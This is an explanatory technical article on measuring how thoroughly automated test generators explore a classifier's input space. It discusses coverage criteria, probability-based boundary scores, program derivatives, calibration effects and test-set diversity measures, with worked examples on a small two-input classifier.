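# Metrics for measuring how thoroughly automated testing explores a classifier's input space

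## What does it mean to explore a classifier's input space thoroughly?

A classifier is a program, usually trained from data, that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a digit reader takes a picture of a handwritten digit and returns a number from 0 to 9, and a loan model takes a dozen facts about an applicant and returns yes or no. Engineers test a classifier by running it on inputs and comparing its predictions with the right answers. Collecting and labelling real inputs is slow and costly, so researchers have built tools that automatically generate test inputs and look for ones the classifier gets wrong.

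When a search finds no failures, the classifier may be sound, or the tool may have tested only a small part of the input space. Researchers have therefore proposed many measures of how thorough a search is. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 papers on just one family of these measures, the earliest from 2017. The measures do not all track the same thing, so a test suite (the set of inputs the classifier has been run on) can score well on one and badly on another.

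### Probabilities, boundaries and valid inputs

Most classifiers give each class a prediction probability, a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers sum to 1 over all classes. The predicted class is the one with the highest number. For a badly written 5, a digit classifier might give 0.55 to "5", 0.40 to "6" and the remaining 0.05 to the other eight digits combined. Despite the name, predictions made with a probability of 0.55 are not guaranteed to be right 55% of the time.

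A classifier's input space is the set of all inputs it could receive, with one dimension for each number in the input. For example, each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels, each with a grey level from 0 to 255. The input space therefore has 784 dimensions, and each point in it is one image.

A classifier's decision boundary consists of the inputs at which the predicted class changes. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weissl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) places the boundary between two classes where the classifier gives both the same probability. Testers are interested in inputs near the boundary because a small change to one can flip the prediction.

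Most of a classifier's input space consists of meaningless inputs. An image with randomly chosen pixels looks like static, but a digit classifier will still return a digit for it, because the classifier accepts any grid of numbers of the right shape. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) call an input valid if a human who knows the domain can confidently assign it one of the domain's labels, so a photograph of a car is not a valid input for an animal classifier.

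A tester can know that an input is valid without knowing its correct label. Testers call the difficulty of determining the right answer the oracle problem, and Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Machine Learning Testing* as particularly severe for trained systems. Testers usually work around it by generating inputs from labelled images and assuming that the original labels still apply, but often they don't. Riccio and Tonella showed people images of house numbers generated by a tool called Sinvad. Of the images on which the judges agreed, 90% were accepted as valid, but only 9% of those valid images still showed the original digit. For the other 91%, a changed prediction was not evidence of a mistake.

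### A classifier with two inputs

Nobody can draw a space of 784 dimensions, so a much smaller classifier helps. Dobslaw and Feldt (2024), in *Automated Boundary Identification for Machine Learning Classifiers*, use one with two numerical inputs, x and y, and the function

g(x) = (x + 2)(x² − 4).

A point (x, y) is in class 1 if it lies above the curve y = g(x) and in class 0 otherwise, so the curve is the decision boundary. The input space is the box in which x runs from −3 to 3 and y from −10 to 30. The curve starts at y = −5 on the left edge, rises to 0 at x = −2, falls to about −9.5 near x = 0.67, and then climbs steeply to 25 at the right edge. The boundary therefore has both gentle and steep stretches.

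Dobslaw and Feldt define only the two hard classes. To give the example a probability as well, for illustration, one can apply the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, to the height of an input above the curve:

p(x, y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(y − g(x)))).

Here p is the probability of class 1, and 1 − p is the probability of class 0. At the input (0, −7), g(0) = −8, so the input lies one unit above the curve and p is 0.73. On the curve, p is exactly 0.5, and five units above it, p is 0.993.

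This classifier cannot fail as it stands, because the same formula determines both the prediction and the right answer. Dobslaw and Feldt treat the formula as the truth and train a decision tree to imitate it. A decision tree sorts inputs through a chain of yes-or-no conditions. The tree's boundary runs in horizontal and vertical steps and cannot follow a smooth curve exactly, so it misclassifies the inputs that fall between the steps and the curve, and these are the failures.

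### One round of a search

Search-based testing generates inputs with an optimisation algorithm, which keeps the inputs that score best on a chosen measure, called the fitness, and varies them to produce new ones. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) presents DeepJanus, a tool that applies these steps to MNIST digits.

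The search starts from images that the classifier gets right, in their experiment 100 pictures of the digit 5. DeepJanus stores each picture as a drawing composed of curves. To vary a picture, it shifts one of the points that shape a curve and turns the drawing back into pixels. It then runs the classifier on the result and computes a score: the probability of the expected class minus the highest probability of any other class. The score is positive while the prediction is right, zero at the boundary and negative once the prediction is wrong. The better candidates go forward to the next round, for up to 4,000 rounds. (DeepJanus in fact works on pairs of similar pictures and multiplies their two scores, so that a negative product marks a pair that straddles the boundary.)

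The two-input classifier can illustrate the same round with single inputs. The search starts from two inputs, (0, −5) and (2, 4), both in class 1. It varies each by adding 0.5 to x and subtracting 1 from y. The fitness is the DeepJanus score, which the search tries to lower. With only two classes, the score is p − (1 − p).

| Input (x, y) | Origin | g(x) | Probability of class 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
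| (0, −5) | start | −8 | 0.953 | 0.905 |
| (2, 4) | start | 0 | 0.982 | 0.964 |
| (0.5, −6) | variant of (0, −5) | −9.375 | 0.967 | 0.934 |
| (2.5, 3) | variant of (2, 4) | 10.125 | 0.0008 | −0.998 |

If the search keeps the best two of the four, it keeps (2.5, 3), which has crossed into class 0, and (0, −5). It drops the variant (0.5, −6) because the curve beneath that point fell by more than the point did. In the next round, the search varies the two points it kept.

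In this table, (2.5, 3) has by far the best score, so further rounds will tend to fill up with variants of it, all on the right-hand side of the box. The fitness function gives no reward for searching the left. Riccio and Tonella had the same problem in preliminary runs, where the search tended to get stuck and covered only a tiny part of the boundary. They added a second fitness function that rewards distance from the inputs already in an archive of good finds. If a new find is too close to an archived one, only the better of the two is kept.

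Other tools implement the loop differently. Dobslaw and Feldt's search starts with two training inputs from different classes and moves them closer together until they differ by less than a thousandth of the data's range in every dimension. For data spanning the box above, these limits would be 0.006 in x and 0.04 in y. The search then starts again with another pair.

### Why nobody tests everything

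With two inputs, brute force is an option. A grid over the box with steps of 0.01 has 601 × 4,001 points, about 2.4 million, and a computer can evaluate the formula at all of them almost instantly.

Testing every possible input is not an option for images. UBC Computer Science's teaching slides *Discrete Math for Data Science* count the possible 28 × 28 images whose pixels are either black or white. With two choices for each of 784 pixels, there are 2^784 images, or roughly 10^236. MNIST's grey levels allow 256 choices per pixel, which gives 256^784 images, or about 10^1888. Testing them all at a billion images a second would take more than 10^1871 years.

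Real experiments can test only a tiny fraction of the 10^1888 possible images. Weissl and colleagues allowed each tool 15,000 runs of the classifier for every boundary input it looked for, and 1.5 million runs on each collection of images. Nearly all of the possible images are static, so 10^1888 exaggerates the task, but nobody has a list of the valid ones to test instead.

Ordinary software has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. According to the syllabus principles in ASTQB's *ISTQB Foundation Level*, a study guide for professional testers, exhaustive testing is impossible except in trivial cases, and testing can show the presence of defects but not their absence. Every test suite for a realistic classifier samples only a very small part of its input space, so "thorough" has to describe the quality of that sample.

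### Four questions behind one word

One small test suite for the two-input classifier consists of the four corners of the box. Another has two inputs, (2.9, 23.5) and (3, 23.5), a tenth of a unit apart.

The four corner tests have much greater reach, meaning they extend farther across the input space, than the close pair. Yet the probability of class 1 is within 0.01 of 0 or 1 at every corner, so these tests reveal little about where the class changes. The close pair is much more informative about how the output responds. The probability falls from 0.87 to 0.18 between its two inputs, so the boundary must run between them, but the pair leaves the rest of the box untested.

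Both suites may find no faults. Suppose training left a copy of this classifier with a small disc around (−1, 20) where it wrongly predicts class 0. Both suites would miss this fault. A third suite with a hundred tests inside the disc would produce a hundred failures, all from one fault, so a raw count of failures can make a tool look better than it is.

Running the classifier four times instead of twice hardly matters here, but the extra computation can matter a great deal when each test takes longer. When Riccio and Tonella applied DeepJanus to the steering of a self-driving car, for example, each test was a simulated drive. Weissl and colleagues fix the budget in runs of the classifier and record the time separately, because the time also depends on how well the tool is written. They use human judges to evaluate the validity of the generated images as a separate measure.

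Much of the field assumes that these questions are linked. Guo and colleagues explain that tools designed to increase coverage are based on the idea that wider exploration makes a test more likely to expose an error. That is plausible, but it is an empirical claim and could be false for any particular measure. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object to equating coverage with the ability to reveal faults. A suite composed only of extreme cases may expose many failures but leave ordinary inputs untested, so its coverage should be low. They also object to equating coverage with diversity, because a suite of very varied extreme cases would still leave ordinary inputs untested.

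### What a coverage criterion needs

A coverage criterion lists items to exercise, and coverage is the share of them that a test suite has exercised. The items may be regions of the input space or parts of the classifier itself, as in neuron coverage, which counts the neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test. Guo and colleagues describe a typical coverage-guided search as running until coverage reaches a preset level or resources run out. The preset level is a useful stopping rule only if coverage behaves sensibly as tests accumulate, and Kim and colleagues set out three properties that coverage should have.

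Adding tests should never lower a coverage score. This property, called monotonicity, means that if every test in suite X is also in suite Y, then f(X) ≤ f(Y), where f is the score. Kim and colleagues show that Neural Coverage, a criterion Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023, can violate it. For a single neuron, Neural Coverage equals the variance of the neuron's output. Two tests that produce outputs of +10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger suite exercises everything the smaller one did. An engineer with a target of 90 would therefore meet it with the first two tests but fall short after adding the other two.

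The order of the tests should not matter either. Yuan and colleagues kept the score from falling by updating it only when a test raises it. But if the ±5 tests come first, the score rises to 25, and the ±10 tests then raise it to 62.5. If the ±10 tests come first, the score rises to 100 and the criterion discards the ±5 tests. Two engineers who run identical tests in different orders could reach opposite decisions about whether to stop. In experiments on real networks, Kim and colleagues found that order alone could lower the value by up to 10.42%.

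Finally, the number should have a known maximum. Variance has no upper limit, so a score of 62.5 cannot be converted to a percentage or used to tell how much work is left. The maximum does not have to be attainable. Kim and colleagues concede that complete coverage is seldom practical even for conventional software, and a region of picture space that contains only static will never receive a valid test.

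A plain grid meets all three conditions. We can divide the two-input classifier's box into 24 cells, each 1 wide and 10 high, and count the cells that contain a test. A filled cell stays filled, the order of the tests does not matter, and the maximum is 24. The four corners score 4 out of 24, or 17%, and the close pair scores 4%. The weakness is that the score depends on the choice of cells. With 240 smaller cells, the same four corners would score under 2%, and nothing about the classifier determines which grid is correct.

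Yuan and colleagues designed Neural Coverage to avoid this sort of arbitrary cut. Kim and colleagues accept that the motive was reasonable, and they think a continuous measure with all three properties may be possible, perhaps one that uses volume, though it could take a lot of computation. They also allow that an unbounded score remains useful for guiding a test generator, which only has to rank candidates against each other.

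## What does a change in prediction probability show?

The probability of class 1 changes sharply between the close pair of tests, (2.9, 23.5) and (3, 23.5), which reveals part of the decision boundary. Researchers have several formulas for scoring an observation like this. Some need two inputs and others only one, and they often differ on which tests are most interesting.

### Scores built from probabilities

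The simplest score is the change in prediction probability between a start input s and a test t. For a class c, it is

Δp(s, t) = |p_c(t) − p_c(s)|,

where p_c is the probability of class c, usually the class predicted at the start. The score runs from 0 to 1. Between (0, −9) and (0, −7), for example, the probability of class 1 rises from 0.27 to 0.73, so the change is 0.46.

The margin describes a single input. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, define it as the largest prediction probability minus the second largest:

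margin(x) = p₍₁₎(x) − p₍₂₎(x).

The badly written 5, with probabilities of 0.55 for "5" and 0.40 for "6", has a margin of 0.15. An input with a margin of zero lies on the boundary. The DeepJanus score is the same difference with a sign, but unlike the margin, it can't be computed without knowing the expected class.

Weissl and colleagues score generated images by boundary distance, which is the distance between the classifier's probabilities and an even split between two classes:

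d(x) = √( Σ_c (p_c(x) − b_c)² ).

Here b_c is 0.5 for each of the two classes and 0 for the others. For the badly written 5, the distance is about 0.11 if the other eight digits share the remaining 0.05 equally. The margin can be small while the boundary distance is large if a third class has much of the probability. For example, if a classifier gives 0.35 to "5", 0.35 to "6" and 0.30 to "8", the margin is 0 but the boundary distance is 0.37.

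With only two classes, the margin is 2|p − 0.5| and the boundary distance is √2 |p − 0.5|, so both rank any set of inputs in the same order. Dang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Test Input Prioritization for Machine Learning Classifiers*, make the more general point that with two classes, all confidence scores prioritise the inputs whose probability is closest to 0.5.

### The program derivative

Unlike these scores, the program derivative takes into account how far apart two inputs are. It comes from the testing of ordinary software. Programmers often make mistakes at the edges of a range, such as being off by one, so testers have long chosen inputs on either side of each edge, a practice called boundary value analysis. Finding the edges was mostly manual work because nobody had a general definition of a boundary that a computer could use.

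Feldt and Dobslaw (2019), in *Towards Automated Boundary Value Testing with Program Derivatives and Search*, proposed one by analogy with calculus. The derivative of a function is the change in its output divided by a very small change in its input. A program's inputs and outputs may be text or dates, which cannot always be subtracted, so Feldt and Dobslaw replaced both subtractions with distance functions. For a program P and inputs a and b, the program difference quotient is

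PDQ(a, b) = d_o(P(a), P(b)) / d_i(a, b),

where d_o measures the distance between outputs and d_i the distance between inputs. Strictly, the program derivative at a is this quotient taken between a and its nearest neighbour. Feldt and Dobslaw expected the quotient for arbitrary pairs to be more useful in a search, since complex data may have no clear nearest neighbour and several directions may matter.

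They tried the idea on a small program that adds two numbers. Its specification forbids negative inputs and any input or sum of 6 or more. They computed the quotient across a grid of inputs and shaded each cell by the result, which made the boundaries visible. When they did the same for a second implementation, the central region was larger because the program accepted sums that the specification forbids. They could draw both maps without the source code or the specification, but they needed the specification to decide which map was wrong.

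*Automated black-box boundary value detection* builds on this work with AutoBVA, a tool that searches for pairs with a high quotient. One program it tests converts a number of bytes into readable text, returning "99.9 kB" for 99,949 bytes and "100.0 kB" for 99,950. AutoBVA measures output distance as the difference in length between the two outputs, which here is one character. The inputs are also 1 apart, so the quotient is 1. The inputs 99,949 and 99,951 produce the same two outputs but are 2 apart, so their quotient is only 0.5. Raising the quotient therefore narrows a pair down to the exact crossing. One crossing AutoBVA found exposed a mismatch between the Julia programming language and its documentation.

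The scores depend on the choice of output distance. Going from 9 to 10 bytes changes the output from "9B" to "10B", while going from 999,949,999 to 999,950,000 bytes changes it from "999.9 MB" to "1.0 GB". The second change scores higher if distance is the difference in output length (2 versus 1), but the first scores higher if distance is based on which characters the outputs have in common (0.75 versus 0.63). Both changes cross a real boundary, and a tester could reasonably prefer either.

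For classifiers, Dobslaw and Feldt use the crudest output distance available, which is 1 if the two predicted classes differ and 0 if they are the same. They also add a small minimum distance δ to the denominator, so that the score stays finite as the inputs converge:

pd(a, b) = d_out(a, b) / (d_in(a, b) + δ).

A tester who can see the probabilities could use the change in probability as the output distance instead.

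### The same pairs in different orders

The two-input classifier shows how much these choices matter. All the pairs below lie on the line x = 0, where the boundary is at y = −8. The quotients leave out δ.

| Pair | Probability of class 1 | Change | Input distance | Quotient with probabilities | Quotient with hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −9) to (0, −7) | 0.269 to 0.731 | 0.462 | 2 | 0.231 | 0.5 |
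| (0, −8.1) to (0, −7.9) | 0.475 to 0.525 | 0.050 | 0.2 | 0.250 | 5 |
| (0, −7.9) to (0, −7.7) | 0.525 to 0.574 | 0.049 | 0.2 | 0.247 | 0 |
| (0, 2) to (0, 5) | 0.99995 to 0.999998 | 0.00004 | 3 | 0.00001 | 0 |

The pair from −9 to −7 has the highest raw change, nine times that of any other pair. It ranks third by the quotient with probabilities. The pair from −7.9 to −7.7 ranks above it without crossing the boundary, because the probability changes slightly faster there. With hard labels, the quotient for the pair from −8.1 to −7.9 is ten times that for the pair from −9 to −7, and the pair from −7.9 to −7.7 scores zero because it doesn't cross the boundary.

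Hard labels are therefore better for locating where the class changes. Measuring how sharply the classifier responds requires the probabilities, but the sharpness varies along the boundary. On this classifier, the steepest possible slope of the probability is 0.25 where the boundary curve is level, at x = −2 and x ≈ 0.67, and about 8.75 at the right edge of the box, where the curve climbs fastest. A search that uses probabilities to find the highest quotient will therefore move toward the right edge, although a crossing there is no more likely to be in the wrong place than one elsewhere.

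### One crossing out of many

Even a pair with a perfect score locates only one point on the boundary. The pair from −8.1 to −7.9 places the boundary at x = 0 to within 0.2, but it does not show where the boundary lies at x = −3 or x = 2. *Automated black-box boundary value detection* explains that a single pair is not enough for ordinary software either, because most programs have several boundaries and each usually spans many inputs. AutoBVA therefore returns a set of pairs, grouped by similarity so that a tester does not have to read hundreds of near-duplicates.

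A change in the predicted class may also be correct. Dobslaw and Feldt point out that two research fields look for small input changes that alter the prediction, but interpret them in opposite ways. Researchers who study adversarial examples treat the new prediction as an error, while those who study counterfactual explanations treat it as correct and use it to explain a decision, for example by showing a rejected loan applicant what would have to change. The change in probability could be identical in both cases.

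For images, the meaning of a change in probability depends on whether the picture still shows its original class. If a tool turns a 5 into a 6, the probability of "5" should fall sharply. No formula based only on the classifier's probabilities can tell whether the picture has changed in this way. Weissl and colleagues therefore asked people to select every class they recognised in a generated image. They counted separately how often people still saw the original class and how often they saw the class the tool was moving towards.

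### Flat ground near 0 and 1

The probability barely changes from (0, 2) to (0, 5), partly because the logistic function compresses differences between large inputs. Its input, the height above the curve, rises by 3, from 10 to 13, which is more than the rise of 2 from (0, −9) to (0, −7). Neural networks compute similar raw scores, called logits, and usually convert them to probabilities with softmax, a version of the logistic function for many classes. Softmax also compresses differences when one class's logit is much higher than the others.

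This flatness makes searching difficult. Moving one unit from (0, 5) towards the boundary changes the probability by only about four millionths, so a search that starts there has almost nothing to guide it. Hard labels make searching even harder, because the quotient is exactly zero unless the two inputs in a pair are on opposite sides of the boundary. *Automated black-box boundary value detection* compares the worst case to finding a needle in a haystack.

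AutoBVA gets past regions where the output doesn't change by taking larger and larger steps. In one example, it starts from 13 February 2022 and lowers the day. The output doesn't change at 12, 10 or 6, but at −2 the program returns an error. A boundary must therefore lie between 6 and −2, and the tool narrows the gap until it reaches days 0 and 1. Dobslaw and Feldt's search avoids these unchanging regions because it starts with two inputs on opposite sides of a boundary. Moving them closer together raises the quotient at every step, as long as they stay on opposite sides.

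A search guided by prediction probability can also miss faults in regions where the probability barely changes. For example, the faulty copy of the classifier wrongly predicts class 0 in a small disc around (−1, 20). If the probabilities outside the disc still follow the formula, a search that starts at (−1, 15) and follows the falling probability of class 1 will move down to the curve at y = −3, away from the disc.

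### When the probabilities are off

A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, give the standard example: predictions made with 80% confidence should be correct about 80% of the time. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

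ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) |acc(b) − conf(b)|.

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) caution in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that the result depends on the choice of bins and is sensitive to small test sets.

Calibrating a classifier changes the size of the probability changes that testers measure. The most common calibration method, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by a constant T before applying softmax. This changes the probabilities but not the predicted class for any input, so the decision boundary stays where it was. For example, moving the logits from (0, −1) to (0, 1) changes each class's probability by 0.46 without scaling, by 0.24 with T = 2, and by 0.76 with T = 0.5.

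The ranking of pairs can also depend on T. With T = 1, the pair from (0, −9) to (0, −7) has a larger change than the pair from (0, −8) to (0, −5), 0.46 versus 0.45. With T = 2, it has a smaller change, 0.24 versus 0.32. The quotient with hard labels is the same for every T.

Real classifiers differ a lot in calibration. Older image networks tended to be overconfident, but Hekler and colleagues found that three newer ones were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt, one of the newer networks, was right 86.2% of the time with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. If a tool produces smaller probability changes on one network than on another, the difference in calibration could be the whole reason. Comparing two tools on the same network avoids this problem.

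Recalibrating the classifier first works well on ordinary images, but much less reliably on the unusual inputs that test generators are designed to produce. On ordinary images, temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the images heavily, however, temperature scaling increased the error of EVA, another newer network, by 0.018 at the fourth of five severity levels and by 0.034 at the fifth. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of geospatial models, fitted the temperature on clean images and tested it on cloudy ones. In one case, the error barely changed, going from 0.400 to 0.403.

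Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks, including medical scans, and found that some methods do improve calibration under realistic shifts. Adding a small number of unrelated images when fitting the calibration was the most effective option for single models. However, better calibration on shifted data often meant worse calibration on ordinary data. A tester therefore can't assume that a 0.1 change in probability means the same thing for a generated image as for an ordinary one.

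### Do these scores point to mistakes?

Poorly calibrated probabilities can still be useful, because a score that gives the wrong failure rate can still rank the likely failures first. Researchers test this in studies of test prioritisation, which aims to order a large set of unlabelled inputs so that people label the misclassified ones early.

On ordinary data, there is strong evidence that prediction probabilities help testers find failures sooner. Liu and colleagues counted the failures found as labelling proceeds and compared the total with that of a perfect order, which scores 1. For the first 500 images on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, a random order scored 0.06 with one network, while orders based on four standard metrics computed from the probabilities scored between 0.53 and 0.55. Over the complete test sets, one of these metrics, DeepGini, beat random order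 on all 14 combinations of data and network.

Ranking by the margin works less well when the inputs are unusual. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure on which a random order scores about 50 and earlier detection scores higher. Ranking by the margin scored 83.9 on ordinary pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST collection, 54.7 on corrupted pictures, and 51.7 on a mixture in which attack algorithms had altered half the images to provoke mistakes.

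Part of this fall occurs because many inputs fail and they cannot all come first, so even a perfect order scores lower. But Li and colleagues' own method scored 66.8 on the same mixture, so a much better order than the margin's was possible. The margin's score fell much less on a set of larger photographs with 100 classes, from 87.0 on ordinary images to 84.5 on the attacked mixture.

Li and colleagues explain that a small margin identifies inputs near the boundary between two classes, but not inputs that look unlike the training data and lie far from any boundary, where the classifier can be both confident and wrong. Their method adds a second score that rises when few training examples of the predicted class lie nearby in the network's internal representation. The method came first in 14 of 18 comparisons. The plain margin, which takes only one subtraction to compute, still tied for the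 best average rank among the 22 competing methods.

Dang and colleagues found a similar gap for simpler classifiers that work on tables of data. Their method uses the probability along with the input's attributes and how easily small changes to the input or the model flip the prediction. On natural data, it beat each competing method, including those that use only the probability, by at least 14.7% on average.

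These experiments mostly rank inputs that already exist, so they don't directly show that a search should create inputs with small margins. Classifiers often mislabel ordinary photographs with small margins, but a generated image with a small margin may be a blend of two digits that people would also disagree about. A search that rewards only small margins will also tend to avoid confident mistakes, which may be more serious.

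### A target for the search or a report on it

A change in prediction probability works much better as a fitness function for a search than as a way to report how the search went. Because the search selects inputs by their fitness, a good final score may show only that the optimisation worked.

Dobslaw and Feldt's tool, ML-BSA, maximises the quotient with hard labels and stops when the two inputs are closer than δ in every dimension. For pairs on a vertical line in the running example, δ is 0.04, so every pair it returns scores between 1/0.08 = 12.5 and 1/0.04 = 25. Twenty pairs at the same spot would have the same average score as twenty spread along the whole curve. Dobslaw and Feldt therefore report the distance from each pair to its nearest neighbours instead.

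The separation is weaker in Weissl and colleagues' work. Their tool, Mimicry, mixes features of two images and tries to minimise

|p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂),

where p₁ is the probability of the original class and p₂ that of the strongest competitor. (It has a second fitness function, which rewards new ways of mixing the images.) They then report boundary distance. The two formulas aren't identical: the three-way split of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30 gets a perfect 0 on the fitness function but a boundary distance of 0.37. With two classes, however, they differ only by a constant factor, so a search that lowers one necessarily lowers the other.

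Mimicry generally achieved smaller boundary distances than DeepJanus and Sinvad, but its search minimises nearly the same quantity. DeepJanus searches for pairs that straddle the boundary, and neither image in such a pair has to be close to an even split between classes. Boundary distance is a fair test of whether a tool can produce ambiguous inputs, but it favours Mimicry when used as a test of exploration.

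Feldt and Dobslaw expected in 2019 that the quotient alone would not be enough to build a useful set of tests, and that the search would need several goals, combining the quotient with a measure of how diverse the whole set is.

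## How can the spread of the tests be measured?

A measure of spread scores a whole set of tests at once, so it can distinguish twenty tests at one spot from twenty spread across the input space. The simplest measures use only the distances between tests. They require no labels or access to the classifier, but some of the most popular ones give their highest scores to badly spread tests.

### Average distance and nearest neighbours

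The mean pairwise distance is the average distance over all pairs of tests:

mean(X) = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} d_ij,

where n is the number of tests and d_ij is the distance between tests i and j. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a comparison of diversity measures, gives its computing cost as proportional to n² times the number of dimensions. Doubling the number of tests therefore quadruples the work.

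A test suite can have a higher mean distance between pairs of tests and still cover the input space less well. Suppose the input space is the line from 0 to 1 and each suite has four tests. The first suite has tests at 0, 0, 1 and 1. Four of its six pairs are 1 apart and the other two are 0 apart, so the mean is 0.67. The second suite has evenly spaced tests at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and its mean is only 0.56. But in the first suite the point 0.5 is 0.5 from the nearest test, while in the second no point is more than 0.17 from a test.

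The same thing happens in two dimensions. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, place 16 points in a unit square. Putting four points in each corner gives a mean pairwise distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while a more even arrangement scores 0.71. Maximising the mean pushes points to the edges and leaves the middle empty.

Adding a useful test can also lower the mean. If the two-input classifier's box runs from 0 to 1 on both axes, the four corner tests have a mean pairwise distance of 1.14. A fifth test in the empty centre lowers it to 0.97. The mean therefore violates the requirement that a coverage score never fall as tests are added, and it can only compare suites of the same size.

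Averaging each test's distance to its nearest neighbour penalises duplicates directly. The suite at 0, 0, 1 and 1 scores 0, and the evenly spaced suite scores 0.33. However, tests at 0, 0, 0 and 1 cover the line no better than tests at 0, 0, 1 and 1, yet they score 0.25 because the test at 1 is far from the others.

### Geometric diversity

Geometric diversity treats each test as an arrow in a space of features and measures the volume that the arrows span. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, define it for a set S as

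G(S) = det(V Vᵀ),

where each row of the matrix V lists the features of one test. Multiplying V by its transpose Vᵀ gives a table of similarities between tests, and the determinant of that table is the squared volume.

If two tests have arrows of length 1 and similarity s, the table has 1s on the diagonal and s in the other two places, so its determinant is 1 − s². The determinant is 0.10 for two nearly identical tests (s = 0.95), 0.96 for two very different tests (s = 0.2), and 0 for two identical tests (s = 1).

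For three tests, Kulesza and Taskar (2012), in *Learning Determinantal Point Processes*, give the determinant as

1 + 2·s₁₂·s₁₃·s₂₃ − s₁₂² − s₁₃² − s₂₃².

This formula can give a higher score when tests become more alike. In an example from Mironov and Prokhorenkova, the third test has similarities of 0.6 and 0.7 with the other two. Raising the similarity between the first two from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the determinant from 0.278 to 0.312. At 0.2, the arrows for the three tests lie close to a single plane and span little volume. Moving the first two closer together makes the arrangement less flat, so the volume increases.

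The determinant also has practical limits. It is zero if any two tests have the same feature values, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues delete duplicates first. It is zero whenever there are more tests than features. If the features are just x and y, any three tests of the two-input classifier score zero, and so do the four corners. For large sets, the determinant can become too big for a computer to store, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues use its logarithm.

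One way to avoid the limit on the number of tests is to calculate similarity from the distance d between tests, for example as e^(−d/ℓ), where ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. But the score then depends on ℓ. Two tests 0.5 apart score 0.63 with ℓ = 1 and more than 0.9999 with ℓ = 0.1.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked whether geometric diversity follows a kind of variety that people would recognise. They drew 20 sets of 100 images from a single class, then replaced some of the images with ones from a second class, then a third, up to ten. Geometric diversity rose with every class they added. The standard deviation of the features also rose, but less steadily. A third measure, based on how well a set of images compresses, hardly changed and took about an hour to compute for one set of 100 images. This is a fairly easy check, since a suite could include all ten classes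 and still have little variety within each.

### The largest gap

Dispersion is the distance from the worst-served point of the input space to its nearest test:

dispersion(X) = max_z min_i d(z, x_i),

where z ranges over the whole space and x_i is the i-th test. Lower is better. Rudolf (2017), in *An Upper Bound of the Minimal Dispersion via Delta Covers*, credits the mathematician Hlawka with the idea and describes it as the radius of the largest ball that contains no point of the set.

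The table compares the measures on the line from 0 to 1. It includes a third suite, at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, which has the lowest dispersion possible with four tests.

| Measure | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 1/8, 3/8, 5/8, 7/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Mean distance to nearest neighbour | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Mean sum of distances to two nearest neighbours | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
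| Geometric diversity with similarity e^(−d) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Dispersion (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.125 |

Of the five measures, only dispersion ranks the third suite first. That suite is a copy of the second, shrunk towards the middle, so all the distances between its tests are shorter. Any measure that gives higher scores for longer distances between tests must rank it below the second. Dispersion is the only one of the five that depends on where the input space ends.

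Its weakness is that one gap determines the whole score. A thousand well-placed tests can have the same dispersion as ten if both suites miss the same corner, and that corner may contain no valid inputs. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes dispersion as hard to compute in many dimensions and potentially too conservative. It gives an alternative that averages over a grid of n points with spacing δ:

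C = 1 − (1/δ) · Σ_j min(d_j, δ) / n,

where d_j is the distance from grid point j to the nearest test. With five grid points on the line, 0.25 apart, the suite at 0, 0, 1 and 1 scores 0.40 and the evenly spaced suite scores 0.73. A score of 1 means that there is a test at every grid point. The price is the same as for any grid, since the score depends on the spacing and the number of grid points explodes as dimensions are added.

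### Can one score avoid all these problems?

Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three requirements for a measure of spread when the number of tests is fixed. The score should rise when any distance between tests increases, it should rise when a new test replaces a duplicate, and tiny changes in distance should change it only slightly. None of the 14 existing measures they examine meets all three. They construct two that do, but computing either one exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast enough for large sets.

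Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Kernel Diversity*, offer a faster measure for points in ordinary Euclidean space. Each test contributes a hill of volume 1 centred on itself, and the score is the total volume beneath the hills, counting overlaps once. On a line with gaps Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on between neighbouring tests, this comes to

1 + Σ_i Δ_i / √(Δ_i² + 4σ²),

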